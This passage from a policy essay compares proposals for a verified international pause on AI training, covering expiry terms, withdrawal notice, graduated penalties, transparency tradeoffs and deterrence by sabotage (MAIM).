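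Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, recommends a first term of five years for an agreement between NATO members and China that caps the computation used in training. In that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes control. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could keep the cap for two more years or let it lapse. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, envisage a halt that might last decades.

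A fixed end date is easy to verify, but reaching it is little evidence that AI has become safe. Finke also warns that if developers were confident the limits would lapse, they could spend the final months preparing to race, so the parties might have to restrict preparations too. Conditions tied to safety would be more accurate but easier to dispute or manipulate. For example, if the parties agreed to raise the cap after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident.

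An unclear end date also encourages hedging, a problem Finke does not discuss. Suppose a government would need six months to rebuild a training team. If it thinks the pause has a 5% chance of ending in any given month, the chance that the pause will end before a new team is ready is 26%, so it will probably keep the old team together. If the pause has a fixed term and could end early only by collapsing, the chance of that over six months is about 3%, using the rate in the 50% estimate above. The government could then disband the team and rebuild it nearer the end of the term.

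A fixed expiry date also changes how a rival should interpret a team that is ready to restart. In the second year of a five-year pause, such a team suggests that the other side either fears the pause will collapse or plans to break out of it. In the last few months, the team may be ordinary preparation for the end of the pause, so a violator could be harder to tell from an honest party. Deciding on renewal early, perhaps a year before the limits expire, would shorten that period.

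Finke would let a state withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. He bases the length of the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that the parties would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. Notice also gives rivals some evidence of a state's intentions, because a state planning a violation would lose the advantage of surprise, while an honest state would lose much less.

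MIRI would demand more from a departing state, which would have 12 months to help disable its large chip clusters and other assets that could lead to superintelligence. That would greatly reduce what the state could do after leaving. But a government that expected to lose its chips if it left honestly might prefer to stay in the agreement and cheat. Requiring only four months' notice makes an honest exit more attractive, but it lets the state leave with nearly everything it kept.

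### Agreed responses and explanations

The review that criticised Plan A's deterrence also faulted the plan for having no agreed steps between complaining about a violation and destroying the other side's compute. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. American experts consider this dangerous but Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until both countries ban it. Kokotajlo replied for the AI Futures Project that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better structure. He thinks even the loose arrangement would improve on the present.

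Under MIRI's proposal, inspectors could demand access within 24 hours when there was a credible concern. If a party was moving towards superintelligence, the others could impose sanctions, then interfere with its computers, then seize, disable or, in extreme cases, destroy its hardware.

Threats of smaller penalties are easier to believe. In the example above, China would destroy American compute only if the chance of losing the race was above 25%. A sanction that cost China only 1 and had a one-in-five chance of stopping the violation would be worth imposing once the chance of losing was above 12.5%. A violator could then no longer assume that China would tolerate any violation that kept this chance below 25%.

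Agreeing on these steps beforehand would also make the responses easier to interpret. If the rules allow a party to reopen a tenth of its sealed chips after a confirmed violation, its rival can recognise this as the agreed penalty instead of mistaking it for a second breakout.

Rivals can set up a channel for explaining suspicious activity without giving up any capability. Friedman favours hotlines, advance notifications and limited access to declared civilian data centres as smaller steps than Plan A. The incident channel between the United States and China could carry such messages if the two governments agreed on what to report. An explanation is most useful when a party offers it before the rival notices the activity, because afterwards a violator would have an explanation ready just as an honest party would. The rival still needs a way to check even an early explanation.

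Plan A would publish almost everything that happens in research data centres, so a government could examine suspicious work without waiting for a reply. The drawback is that hidden projects could read it too. One of the plan's writers has made rough guesses at the tradeoff:

| Arrangement | Safety-relevant information that outsiders get | AI progress that leaks to hidden projects |
|---|---|---|
| Publish almost all training code and methods | 90% | 38% |
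| Let isolated auditors see them and publish edited reports | 40% | 24% |
| Let isolated auditors send out only a periodic yes or no | Close to 0% | 7% |

The last arrangement resembles the filter Daley wants. It would protect secrets well, but it could not show why a laboratory had run an unusual experiment. A rival that feared a misunderstanding more than a covert project would want one of the other two arrangements.

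### Deterrence by sabotage

Even without an agreement, a state could also threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a strategy published in 2025, rivals would respond to any aggressive bid for dominance through AI with preventive sabotage. The methods range from covertly degrading a training run to striking a data centre. MAIM's proponents believe the leading powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

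*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* summarises the argument that governments should prepare to sabotage rivals' AI development competently and tell those rivals in advance which acts would provoke which response. If no country can build superintelligence alone without provoking sabotage, development has to proceed on terms that other countries at least tacitly accept. Development would then be slower, and no single country or company could dominate.

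The threat of sabotage has one advantage over Plan A, which is that a state can make it without a host country or treaty. It may also discourage a breakout during a pause, because a large secret training run would be at risk until it finished. But the saboteur must first judge whether a rival's activity is a breakout, and retained capabilities make that difficult. In the inspection example, nine of the 17 alarms were false, so a government that sabotaged the other side after every alarm would hit a compliant party more often than a violator.

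Preparations for sabotage are also hard to interpret. A state that wants to be able to disrupt a training run may have to break into its rival's networks long beforehand. If the rival discovers the intrusion, it cannot tell whether the state meant to use that access only after a breakout. *To MAIM or Not to MAIM* argues that the race for AI increases the incentive for a first strike on a competitor's AI infrastructure, and calls MAIM unrealistic. The paper proposes making systems more expensive to knock out, as cybersecurity specialists do.

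Stronger defences would make a first strike less attractive, but during a pause they could raise suspicion. A government that fears sabotage may bury its data centres, spread its chips over more sites and admit fewer inspectors, as would a government planning to violate the pause. A reader commenting on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* complained that the strategy presented favoured developments as inevitable, apparently in an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. If both governments come to expect sabotage, each has more reason to hide the capabilities it keeps, and these will then look more like a breakout to the other side.

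Plan A limits this danger by defining in advance which compute is exposed and which reserves are safe. MAIM offers no such assurance, so a government that kept chips for hospitals or as insurance could not be sure that its rival would spare them. MAIM's threat could still support a pause if it applied only to a confirmed breakout and the parties had agreed which reserves were off limits.

Carrying out a threat to strike a rival's data centres may make its remaining capabilities harder to assess, as happened after the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites. A strike would destroy chips that inspectors had already counted, but the engineers and any hidden copies of the weights might survive. The rival's government would then have little reason to let the inspectors back in.
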